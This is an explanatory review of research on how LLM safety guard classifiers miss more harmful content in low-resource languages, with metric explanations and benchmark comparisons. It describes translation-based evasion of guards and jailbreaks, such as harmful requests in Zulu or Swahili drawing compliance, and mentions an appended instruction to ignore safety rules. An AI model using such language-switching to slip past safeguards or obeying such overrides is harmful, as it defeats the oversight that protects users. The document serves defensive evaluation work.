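# Low-Resource-Language Translation and the Failure of LLM Guard Classifiers

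## Guard classifiers, low-resource languages and how detection is measured

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model separate from an AI assistant that labels a user's prompt or the assistant's answer safe or unsafe. Developers have trained guards largely on English examples or machine translations of them, and many guards miss more of the same harmful content when it is in a language with little text available for training. A harmful request may then go unflagged because somebody translated it on purpose, or because it came from a person who speaks that language at home. Published answers on how large the loss is, and whether translating the text into English repairs it, depend a good deal on what each study counted.

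### Guards and refusals

Many current guards follow a design from Meta. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a general language model with 7 billion parameters to act as a classifier. An in-house team labelled 13,997 prompts and answers, of which three quarters were used for training and the rest for testing. At run time, the guard receives a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any categories violated. The probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first word serves as a score, and operators can choose how high it must be for text to be flagged.

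Classifying prompts and classifying answers are separate tasks in this design, because users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly supply them. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. An input guard, which judges prompts, should allow the harmless question, but an output guard, which judges answers, should block the harmful reply.

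The input guard acts before the assistant generates anything. A flagged request can be blocked, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard for prompts only, also lists routing it elsewhere, logging it, escalating it and sending it for further review. The output guard acts on the answer, either once it is finished or as it streams out. A product may use both kinds, one, or neither.

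The assistant sits between the two guards and may itself refuse the request. A refusal comes from the assistant's own safety training, in the same weights that write its answers. A guard has its own weights, training data and list of supported languages, and an operator can replace it without changing the assistant. In a product with both guards, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the input guard misses the prompt, the assistant complies and the output guard misses the answer. These three failures are unlikely to be independent, because guards usually start as general language models, and a language that was scarce in the assistant's training text was probably scarce in the guard's too.

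The concern about languages began with studies of models' refusals. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 refused harmful requests much less reliably in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic than in English. Human annotators read GPT-4's outputs and marked whether each one engaged with the request, rejected it or was unclear. The study did not test a guard, though readers could think it did because it refers to GPT-4's "safety filter" and "content safety guardrail", terms that elsewhere describe a guard. The other founding study, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also scored a model's answers.

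Later work often cites the two refusal studies as evidence about classifiers. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) does so when it says that the language question has "a known bad answer" for safety classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) more carefully separates what a model will generate from what a moderator will flag, and adds that both depend on recognising harm in the language of the input. Because of that shared dependence, the refusal studies are a reason to suspect that guards have the same weakness, but they do not give a miss rate for any guard.

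This distinction matters in practice because improving an assistant's refusals does not improve a guard that somebody downloaded two years earlier. Refusals have changed since 2023. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites a 2026 replication by Marx and Dunaiski in which newer commercial models largely withstood single translated requests, although longer conversations in the same languages still drew harmful answers in roughly 42% to 71% of cases.

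In refusal studies, an assistant can also misunderstand a prompt and reply with nonsense, an outcome that guard studies mostly lack. When Deng and colleagues tested Llama2-chat, an open model, in low-resource languages, only 1.69% of its answers were unsafe, but 33.12% were invalid. They could not tell whether the unsafe rate was low because the model was safe or because it failed to understand the prompts. A guard like Llama Guard has no "invalid" label, so it labels even text it processes badly as safe or unsafe.

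### What "low-resource" means

Most studies in this field sort languages into resource tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for large language models. Deng and colleagues, following an earlier convention, call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, English makes up 41.06% of the pages in a 2026 crawl, German 5.98% and Assamese 0.004%, or about ten thousand English pages for each Assamese one. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because language-identification software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

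A language's web share is a poor guide to how many people speak it. Bengali is the standard example. Deng and colleagues place it in the low tier but report 285 million native speakers, while *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) puts the number nearer 230 million. German, which is well within the top tier, has 135 million speakers by *M-GATE*'s count, far fewer than even the lower estimate for Bengali.

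A language's resource tier also depends on when the web was crawled and how the tiers are defined. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) applied the same thresholds to a crawl from November 2024, which moved Bengali up to the medium tier. Yong and colleagues used a different taxonomy, based on both labelled and unlabelled data, that puts Bengali in the middle tier and Hindi in the top one. Swahili makes up less than 0.1% of the web, but Onuoha and colleagues treat it as a middle-tier language because developers can find more datasets for it than for Hausa.

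This can change a headline result. Deng and colleagues' main experiment had three languages in each tier, and ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.32% in the medium tier to 14.92% in the low tier. Moving Bengali up a tier, as the newer crawl would, changes the averages to about 15.6% for medium and 8.3% for low, which reverses the trend. For GPT-4, the same move narrows the gap, to 6.3% for medium and 8.9% for low, but doesn't reverse it. This is only a sensitivity test, since the 2023 models learned from older crawls, and it covers the models' answers rather than guard classifiers. Still, an average over three languages is fragile, and results for individual languages deserve more trust than tier averages.

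Web share may also be the wrong measure for guards. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers, found no agreed definition of the term "low-resource". The papers drew on social and political conditions, people and devices, data and tools, and how much say a community has over its own language technology. A shortage of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%, while a shortage of online data accounted for 6.9%. Web text mainly helps a model process a language, whereas labelled examples of harmful and harmless messages teach a guard to tell the two apart. A language could have plenty of web text and almost no labelled examples. Languages in the same data class can also differ widely in number of speakers; isiZulu, for example, has about six times as many as Konkani.

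Mustafa and Wu divide the problem more usefully, into scarcity of data, evaluation and institutions (research groups, trained annotators, money). Bengali is short of web text by the older count but now has its own safety benchmarks, which many languages lack. Of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 7 focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general-ability benchmarks they examined. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, are largely missing. For most of those languages, a guard's miss rate is unknown rather than known to be high.

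Even for a well-covered language, an overall score can hide how a guard performs on particular varieties. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of moderation in Taiwan, argues that a guard's support for Chinese does not show that it works on Taiwanese usage.

### Counting a guard's errors

Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, first in English and then in a careful translation. In English, a guard flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 50 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 90%, and its miss rate is the remaining 10%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 900 out of 950, or about 95%.

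F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 on the English test is about 0.92. In the low-resource language, the guard flags 600 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. Recall falls to 60%, the false-positive rate rises to 20%, precision is 75% and F1 is about 0.67. The detection drop (the fall in recall or F1 on matched content) is 30 percentage points for recall and about 0.26 for F1.

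A reader who saw only the two F1 scores would know that the guard got worse and would not know how. Very different guards can score 0.67 on this test:

| Invented guard | Harmful flagged (of 1,000) | Harmless flagged (of 1,000) | Precision | F1 | AUC from verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Low-resource language | 600 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
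| Flags rarely | 500 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Flags everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The guard that rarely flags anything and the guard that flags everything have the same F1 score. The first misses half of all harmful content but never flags harmless content, while the second catches all the harm but makes the product unusable.

Real results have the same ambiguity. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.72 for Llama Guard 3, a later model in Meta's series, on a large set of multilingual prompts. Its precision was 0.96 and its recall was 0.58, so nearly everything it flagged was harmful, but it missed about two in five harmful prompts. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages, precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.29. These scores pool several languages and have no English baseline, so they do not measure a drop in detection, but they show that the guard's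 main weakness was missing harmful prompts.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger found both increased false positives and reduced recall in one experiment. They tested 19 guards that approve or block an AI agent's next action, such as a bank transfer, and translated only the user's request, leaving the action and its correct label unchanged. Among guards with at least 12 billion parameters, every statistically significant change was in false positives, and the large ones were all increases, up to 5.0 percentage points. Every significant loss of recall, up to 7.4 points, came from a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Lost recall is the more serious problem for an operator, because missed attacks threaten security and may go unnoticed, while extra false alarms are a nuisance. To control for verdicts that flip for reasons unrelated to language, Demirkiran and Ernstberger made trivial changes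 to the spacing of the English requests, counted the flips that followed and subtracted them.

Another weakness of precision and F1 is that they depend on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test. Real traffic is mostly harmless. If the invented English guard screened 1,000 harmful prompts among 99,000 harmless ones, its 5% false-positive rate would produce 4,950 false alarms. Precision would fall to about 15% and F1 would be 0.26 instead of 0.92, even though recall and the false-positive rate would not change. F1 scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and a fair comparison between languages needs the same items in each.

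All of these measures also assume a fixed cut-off on the guard's score, whereas AUC (area under the curve) doesn't need one. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column of the table gives AUC calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, in which case it equals the average of recall and the share of harmless items that pass. The guard that flags everything gets 0.50, the same as guessing.

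AUC helps to tell two faults apart. If recall falls in a new language but AUC does not, the guard still ranks harmful text above harmless text and its scores have merely shifted, so a different cut-off for that language may recover much of the lost recall. If AUC falls too, a lower cut-off raises recall only by also increasing false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues found both faults in a multilingual toxicity classifier that they ran on hate-speech test cases. Its typical score for harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so no single cut-off would work for both languages. Its AUC was also only between 0.52 and 0.64 in all eleven languages, so better calibration would not have fixed the classifier.

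They also show that reporting only one type of error can mislead. A simple list of offensive words missed every case of implicit hate in Arabic, but it flagged only 4.3% of harmless Arabic test cases, compared with 52.7% of harmless English ones. Reported alone, the 4.3% would make the list seem fair to Arabic speakers.

Small test sets can make a guard appear to work better in some languages than in others through chance alone. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a guard with a true error rate of exactly 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test items per language, the measured error rates for the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points; with 400 items, the gap was 4.6. A language's last place in a ranking therefore does not by itself show that the guard serves its speakers worse.

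### Uses of the term "back-translation"

Researchers use the term "back-translation" for several procedures. One is a defence on live traffic, in which software translates each prompt or answer into English and a guard classifies the English version. "Translate-then-classify" is a clearer name for this defence. It lets an operator keep a guard that works well in English, but detection then depends on whether the harmful meaning survives the translation.

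Deng and colleagues translated the assistants' answers into English before grading them, and judged that safety is simple enough to assess without high-quality translation. They could cite the close agreement between human graders and GPT-4 (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) as support, but both graded the English translations. Harm that the translator had removed or invented would therefore not show up as disagreement, so the assumption needs a direct test.

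A back-translation check tests the quality of training or test items translated from English by translating them back and seeing whether the meaning and the safety label are intact. Without such a check, a drop in detection may be partly due to translation errors. Yong and colleagues saw GPT-4 misread "script" in a translated request about computer code as the script of a play. If a translation itself contains a similar error, the prompt may have become harmless while keeping its "harmful" label, and a guard that correctly passes it is counted as having missed it.

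Back-translation is least reliable in the languages where researchers most depend on it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger could read German and Turkish and reviewed those translations themselves. For Swahili and Amharic, they relied on back-translations to check 116 translated instructions and repaired four, all in Amharic. A good back-translation is some evidence of quality, but it comes from the same kind of system whose competence in the language is in doubt. Such a system can produce sensible English from a clumsy sentence that would baffle a native speaker. Onuoha and colleagues describe a pipeline that put Hausa and Swahili material through identical steps. A set of Hausa texts fell below the pipeline's own threshold for translation quality, while the Swahili texts cleared it easily. If a guard scored worse on those Hausa texts than on the Swahili, it might be weaker in Hausa, or the Hausa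 translations might be worse.

The same term also names a defence that has little to do with languages, in which a model infers the prompt from an assistant's answer and the system then checks the inferred prompt.

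## Four guards tested across three resource tiers

In October 2024, Yang, Roth and colleagues published the first broad comparison of guards by resource tier, *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*. They tested four downloadable guards on prompts in English and eighteen other languages. They call their study the first systematic one of how guards handle many languages. That is fair given its breadth, but researchers had already tested guards in low-resource languages with RTP-LX, as *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) notes. Most of the four guards now have newer successors, but the results give a baseline for later work and show how much a drop in detection depends on the test set.

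### The guards and the test sets

Two of the guards came from Meta. The model card for the newer one, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, lists eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Llama Guard 2 supports only English, according to a reply to the user felfri in *Language capabilities*, on the model's discussion page.

The third guard was NVIDIA's Aegis-Defensive. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024, *AEGIS*) made it by training the original Llama Guard further on 11,000 human-labelled examples. Annotators could mark a doubtful case "Needs Caution", and the Defensive version was trained to treat those cases as unsafe. Yang and colleagues did not test the Permissive version, which was trained to treat them as safe.

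The fourth guard was MD-Judge, which *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned from the open model Mistral-7B to judge a question together with its answer. Yang and colleagues gave it only prompts, so its scores come from a task it was not built for. Their study covers only input guards, since all of its tests are on prompts.

Three of the seven datasets were originally in English: 1,199 items from the Aegis test set, 1,680 from OpenAI's Moderation set and 1,000 from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. Yang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate these into eight languages. The high-resource tier was Chinese, German and Russian; the medium tier was Arabic, Korean and Indonesian; and the low tier was Bengali and Swahili. Only German is on Llama Guard 3's list of supported languages.

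The other four datasets were already multilingual: RTP-LX, PTP (another toxicity collection), XSafety and MultiJail, the harmful prompts Deng and colleagues built for their refusal study. PTP has different prompts in each language, so differences between its scores across languages don't measure a drop in detection.

### Scores by tier

Yang and colleagues published tier averages only for Aegis-Defensive. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100 here. The last column gives the score a guard would get by flagging everything, calculated from the mix of items in each dataset.

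| Test set | English | High | Medium | Low | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 84.95 | 82.63 | 77.92 | 66.69 | about 79 |
| Moderation | 69.33 | 63.90 | 61.01 | 52.18 | about 47 |
| ToxicChat | 63.83 | 53.70 | 45.00 | 23.08 | about 13 to 23 |

F1 falls at every step on every dataset, and the largest drop is always from the medium to the low tier. Between English and the low tier, the guard's F1 falls by 18 points on Aegis, 17 on Moderation and 41 on ToxicChat.

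The Moderation row was run under different conditions from the other two. Its English score for Aegis-Defensive, 69.33, comes from a prompt that contains the dataset's own safety policy. With the default instructions, the score is 66.75. The row's other figures seem to come from the policy prompt too. Weighted by number of languages, they average 59.9, which is closer to the 60.66 reported for non-English text with the policy than to the 56.40 reported without it. The drop within the row is therefore probably a fair comparison.

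The English baselines look sound. Ghosh and colleagues had reported F1 scores of 0.85 on Aegis, 0.68 on Moderation and 0.64 on ToxicChat for the same guard.

The last column changes how to interpret the Aegis row. The Aegis test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 marked "Needs Caution". According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluators always count the "Needs Caution" items as unsafe, which makes about two thirds of the set harmful. A guard that flagged everything would therefore have perfect recall and 66% precision, for an F1 of 79. Aegis-Defensive scored below that in the medium tier and well below it in the low tier. Its low-tier score is also lower than the F1 from flagging everything if the "Needs Caution" items are left out (76) or counted as safe (70).

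This is a known property of F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by labelling every item positive, and that this score approaches 1 when positives are common. So 66.69 can look like a moderate decline from 84.95 even though an operator could have beaten it by blocking every message. The guard may still have learned something about Bengali or Swahili and just had a badly placed cut-off. An AUC would help settle this, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

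Harmful items are rarer in the other two datasets. *Granite Guardian* (2024) counts 522 harmful prompts among the 1,680 in the Moderation set. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a toxicity rate of 7.10% across its whole dataset, while *Granite Guardian* used a test portion in which 362 of 2,853 prompts, or 12.7%, were harmful. The share of harmful prompts in Yang and colleagues' subset is unknown, so the table gives a range. At the upper end of that range, the guard's low-tier score is barely better than the score from flagging every prompt.

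### False alarms and missed harm

On the Aegis data, Aegis-Defensive flagged many more harmless prompts in low-resource languages than in English. Yang and colleagues describe this as a tendency to misclassify non-English prompts as unsafe, but do not test why it happens. One plausible cause is that the guard was trained to answer "unsafe" in doubtful cases. If Swahili text is hard for the model to interpret, more of it may look doubtful. The Permissive version would have been a good control, because it has the same base model and training data and differs only in how it treats doubtful cases.

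Extra false alarms lower F1 much more on datasets where most items are harmless. Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful prompts in every language, but its false-positive rate rises from 5% in English to 30% in Swahili. On a set with ToxicChat's 7.1% toxicity rate, F1 would fall from about 65 to 28. On the Aegis set, where harmless items are the minority, it would fall only from about 88 to 82. The collapse on ToxicChat could therefore come entirely from false alarms, without the guard missing any more harmful prompts.

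The Aegis result is harder to explain that way. With that set's mix of harmful and harmless prompts, an F1 of 84.95 requires recall of at least 74%. If recall had stayed at 74% in the low tier, the guard would have had to flag about 90% of harmless prompts to score 66.69. At any lower false-positive rate, recall must have fallen below 74%. Low-tier recall was between 50% and 76%, so the guard probably missed more harmful prompts and also flagged more harmless ones.

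MD-Judge failed differently. Its F1 on the Aegis set was 84.62 in English, almost the same as Aegis-Defensive's, but 35.30 in the other eight languages. A score that low implies it caught at most about a third of the harmful prompts, whatever its false-positive rate. An operator comparing only the two guards' English scores could not have known that Aegis-Defensive would overblock in other languages and MD-Judge would miss most harmful prompts.

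### Recall on harmful prompts alone

MultiJail has 315 prompts in each language, all harmful. False positives are impossible on such a set, so precision is always 1 and F1 depends on recall alone:

F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall), which gives recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

For MD-Judge in English, the formula gives 0.9231 ÷ 1.0769, or 85.7%, which is 270 of the 315 prompts. The other three guards' English scores also convert to whole numbers of prompts, which suggests that the formula matches how Yang and colleagues scored the guards.

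| Guard | F1, English | F1, nine other languages | Recall, English | Recall, nine other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.47 | 83.76 | 90% | about 72% |
| MD-Judge | 92.31 | 37.05 | 86% | about 23% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.25 | 62.66 | 60% | about 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.23 | 76.70 | 67% | about 62% |

The recall figures for the other languages are approximate. Three of the four F1 scores can't result from flagging a whole number of the 2,835 translated prompts, so Yang and colleagues probably calculated F1 for each language and then averaged. Converting an average F1 to recall slightly underestimates the average recall when scores differ between languages. For example, if MD-Judge had an F1 of 67 in half of the languages and 7 in the other half, its average F1 would be 37, which converts to a recall of 23%, but its actual average recall would be 27%. This difference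 is small compared with the fall from 86%.

MD-Judge's miss rate rose from about one in seven harmful prompts to more than three in four. The unfamiliar task of judging prompts without answers cannot explain this increase, because MD-Judge did the same task in English and outperformed both of Meta's guards.

Llama Guard 3 had the smallest drop, about 5 points of recall, even though it supports only two of the nine languages, Italian and Thai. But it already missed a third of the harmful prompts in English. Aegis-Defensive lost 18 points and still caught more harmful prompts in the other languages than Llama Guard 3 did. A small drop means that a guard is consistent across languages, not that it is good at catching harm. MultiJail has no harmless prompts, so its results don't show how much of Aegis-Defensive's lead came from flagging prompts indiscriminately.

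Yang and colleagues also tested prompts that mix English with other languages, and report a significant drop in performance. All four guards did worse on these prompts than on English ones. Compared with fully translated prompts, only Llama Guard 3 did worse, by about 1.5 points, while MD-Judge improved from 37.05 to 49.64, and the English words seem to have helped it. In another test, the translated prompts followed an English instruction meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and MD-Judge's F1 reached 99.57. It most likely recognised the English instruction, since it had missed most of the same requests without one.

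### A higher score outside English

Contrary to the pattern, Aegis-Defensive scored higher on XSafety in the other languages than in English, with an F1 of 73.12 compared with 67.61. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this dataset, which has 2,800 items in each of ten languages, with machine translations corrected by professional translators. Yang and colleagues treat every item as unsafe, so the same conversion as before gives a recall of about 51% in English and 58% in the other languages.

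They suggest that over-flagging explains the anomaly. A guard that flags unfamiliar text more readily will flag both harmful and harmless items more often, and on a set without harmless items every extra flag counts as a success. A guard that flagged all non-English text would score a perfect 100 in those languages.

The explanation is probably right, but over-flagging in low-resource languages alone does not fully account for the average F1. Bengali is the only one of XSafety's nine non-English languages that Yang and colleagues place in the low tier. Even if the guard had flagged every Bengali prompt and matched its English score in the other eight languages, the average F1 would have been about 71, below the 73.12 they report. The guard must also have flagged more prompts in at least one better-resourced language than it did in English.

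XSafety's labels make the problem worse, because Wang and colleagues designed the dataset to test whether an assistant's answers are safe. Some of its prompts are risky only if the assistant handles them badly, such as a user saying that life feels meaningless, or a request for a list of pornographic sites to block. A guard could reasonably pass both, but doing so would lower its score on this dataset. The next year, four of the same researchers used only six of XSafety's fourteen topics in *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025). Llama Guard 3 had an English F1 of 64.48 in that test, compared with 42.65 on the full set. Many of the apparent misses in English may have come from disagreement over what counts as a harmful prompt.

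### Putting the dataset's policy in the prompt

Disagreement of this kind affects the other datasets too. Each guard has learned its own list of harm categories, and Meta warns that a guard should do better on data labelled under a matching policy. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 94.7 on English prompts in Meta's internal tests, but Yang and colleagues measured 78.21 on Moderation, 68.82 on Aegis and 46.29 on ToxicChat, all in English. Aegis-Defensive has an advantage on the Aegis set because Ghosh and colleagues labelled its training data and that test set under the same policy. It is therefore safer to compare one guard across languages than to compare two guards on one dataset.

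An operator can replace the list of categories in a guard's prompt without retraining the guard. Yang and colleagues tried this on Moderation and RTP-LX, replacing each guard's default categories with the dataset's own. F1 rose in 14 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was for Llama Guard 2 on RTP-LX, from 40.33 to 53.26 in English and from 35.80 to 51.75 in other languages. F1 fell only for MD-Judge on non-English Moderation prompts, by 3.5 points, and for Aegis-Defensive on English RTP-LX prompts, by 1.3 points.

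Yang and colleagues conclude that a customised policy is necessary for detecting unsafe content in many languages, but their results support a weaker claim. The new policy usually helped in English as well, and the gap between English and the other languages narrowed in four of the eight pairings of guard and dataset and widened in the other four. On the Moderation dataset, MD-Judge's gap grew from 10 points to 17. Telling a guard which definition of harm to apply brings its classifications closer to the labels, but does little to improve its performance in a language it handles badly. Two of the RTP-LX scores also need checking, because MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3 both score 50.19 on non-English text under the new policy, which may be a copying error. Without those two pairings, the gap narrowed in three and widened in three.

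### Translation quality, coverage and newer guards

The tier results all depend on Google Translate, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have affected the results. They report no back-translation check, so the true drop in detection for Bengali and Swahili could be smaller than the 17 to 41 points in the tier table.

MultiJail partly tests whether machine translation explains the failures, because Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate its prompts. A second group verified a sample, with a target pass rate above 97%. MD-Judge's recall also collapsed on MultiJail, so machine translation does not fully explain the problem. However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) traces some outlying results on MultiJail to severe mistranslations.

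Two languages are also a small sample for a tier. A newer web crawl moves Bengali up to the medium tier, which would make the low-tier column an average of one medium-resource language and Swahili. The results provide little evidence about Hausa or Zulu, and none about commercial moderation services, which Yang and colleagues left out because open guards were cheaper and more flexible to test.

The results also don't cover output guards, where the drop may be larger. In Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3, recall on prompts fell from 94.3% in English to 89.9% on multilingual data. Recall on assistants' answers fell from 93.1% to 80.5%, while the false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 3.3%.

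The first Aegis guard flagged too much outside English, but its successor, Aegis 2.0, missed most harmful prompts there. *MrGuard* tested Aegis 2.0, which was trained on about 30,000 English examples, on MultiJail. Its F1 was 86.69 in English and averaged 19.08 over Swahili and two fairly well-resourced languages, Italian and Korean, which corresponds to recall of about 77% and 11%. Llama Guard 3 scored 80.68 on the English prompts in the same test, within half a point of its 2024 result, so the measurements seem repeatable.

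Guards have changed faster than their lists of officially supported languages have grown. NVIDIA's 2025 guard, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, supports nine languages, but not Bengali or Swahili. Other developers' guards, including Qwen3Guard and the 17-language guard in *PolyGuard* (2025), were trained on more languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every model family still scored highest in English.

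## PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, and an independent test of both

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, both released in 2025, were trained on many languages. Their developers reported smaller drops in performance outside English than Yang and colleagues had found for most older guards. Sabadin and colleagues later tested both on hate-speech cases that native speakers had written or checked. In Arabic, and in Hindi typed in Latin letters, the guards distinguished hateful from harmless text little better than chance, although PolyGuard's training data included both languages.

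### PolyGuard's training data and scores

*PolyGuard* describes a guard for 17 languages: English, ten other European languages (Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Dutch, Swedish, Polish, Czech and Russian), Arabic, Hindi, Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Its developers fine-tuned several general language models on 1.91 million pairs of prompts and answers. About 1.47 million of these pairs are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. The main version of the guard has 7 billion parameters.

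Translation quality depended heavily on the choice of model. An automatic judge rated 1,691 of 1,725 Hindi prompts as bad translations when they came from a model that does not support Hindi, but only 69 when they came from one that does. The developers say they could not extend their method to low-resource languages because no multilingual models were good enough for those languages.

Each translation kept the safety label of its English original. To check that the labels still fitted, the developers had three people judge each of 50 items in every language except English. The majority nearly always gave the English text and its translation the same label, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Individual annotators agreed much less, at 0.46. Translation therefore seems to have rarely changed which label fitted, but many of the labels were debatable to begin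 with.

PolyGuard's F1 fell by about 5 points on the translated Aegis prompts from Yang and colleagues' study. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three sets of human labels.

| Guard | English | Translated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 87.85 | 83.00 | −4.9 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 84.71 | 72.89 | −11.8 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 83.89 | 75.15 | −8.7 |
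| DuoGuard | 83.37 | 59.10 | −24.3 |
| MD-Judge | 82.98 | 42.54 | −40.4 |
| Google's moderation service | 74.54 | 73.60 | −0.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73.30 | 63.82 | −9.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.39 | 62.15 | −5.2 |

DuoGuard, another multilingual guard, beat Llama Guard 3 by 16 points in English but trailed it by 3 on the translated prompts. According to *PolyGuard*, DuoGuard's developers had evaluated it only on four very well-resourced languages. Llama Guard 3's score dropped about as little in translation as PolyGuard's, but its English score was much lower. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score roughly 79 on this test set, and only the larger PolyGuard model beats that on the translated prompts.

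PolyGuard's score may have dropped more in some languages than its average of 83.00 suggests. The translated set has eight languages, and three of them (Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili) are not among PolyGuard's 17. If the guard matched its English score in the other five, and the average weights all eight equally, those three would average about 75. The developers did not publish the scores separately, so this test does not show how well PolyGuard works in Bengali or Swahili.

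The developers also built a benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, on which PolyGuard scored 87.12 for harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 scored 67.98. That gap probably overstates PolyGuard's advantage, because the benchmark was translated from the same English dataset as most of its training data. One of the developers' experiments suggests how much this overlap helps. A version trained only on translations averaged about 20 points higher across the PolyGuardPrompts tasks than a version trained only on real conversations, but the two tied at about 74.6 on a separate group of multilingual tests.

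On text that people posted online, the main PolyGuard model caught 84% of the unsafe items in a Portuguese collection and 85% in an English one, but 65% in a Ukrainian collection and only 46% in a set of Thai tweets. PolyGuard was trained on Thai but not Ukrainian. The collections differ in content and labelling, so these figures don't measure a detection drop, but they show that a guard can miss more than half of what a dataset counts as toxic in a language it was trained on.

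### Qwen3Guard's third label and its 119 languages

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The guards label content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

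The developers produced this third label mostly by machine. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one that leaned towards "unsafe" and one that leaned towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the other half, and if the two models disagreed on an item, the developers labelled it "controversial". The label therefore marks text near the boundary between safe and unsafe, whether or not people disagree about it.

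The choice of mode matters much more outside English. Zhao and colleagues report these F1 scores on the toxic prompts of RTP-LX:

| Guard and mode | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 90.2 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, loose | 73.9 | 39.4 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
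| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 78.6 |

The 8B model scores 8 points lower in strict mode and 31 points lower in loose mode on the average of 30 other languages than in English. The drop is probably larger in loose mode because the model more often labels toxic prompts in those languages controversial instead of unsafe. An operator who chose loose mode to reduce false alarms in English would lose far more detection in other languages than in English.

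Model size also matters more outside English. In strict mode, the smallest and largest models are 2 points apart in English and 12 points apart in the 30 other languages. The gap between the two PolyGuard models in the Aegis table widens similarly, from 3 points in English to 10 in translation. A small guard that scores nearly as well as a larger one on English tests may be a poor choice for a product with users in many countries.

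In its release announcement, Qwen says the guard supports 119 languages and dialects with "consistent, high quality safety performance". The list has separate entries for eight varieties of Arabic. It includes Bengali and Swahili but not Hausa, Amharic or Zulu. The scores above do not seem consistent, even among fairly well-resourced languages.

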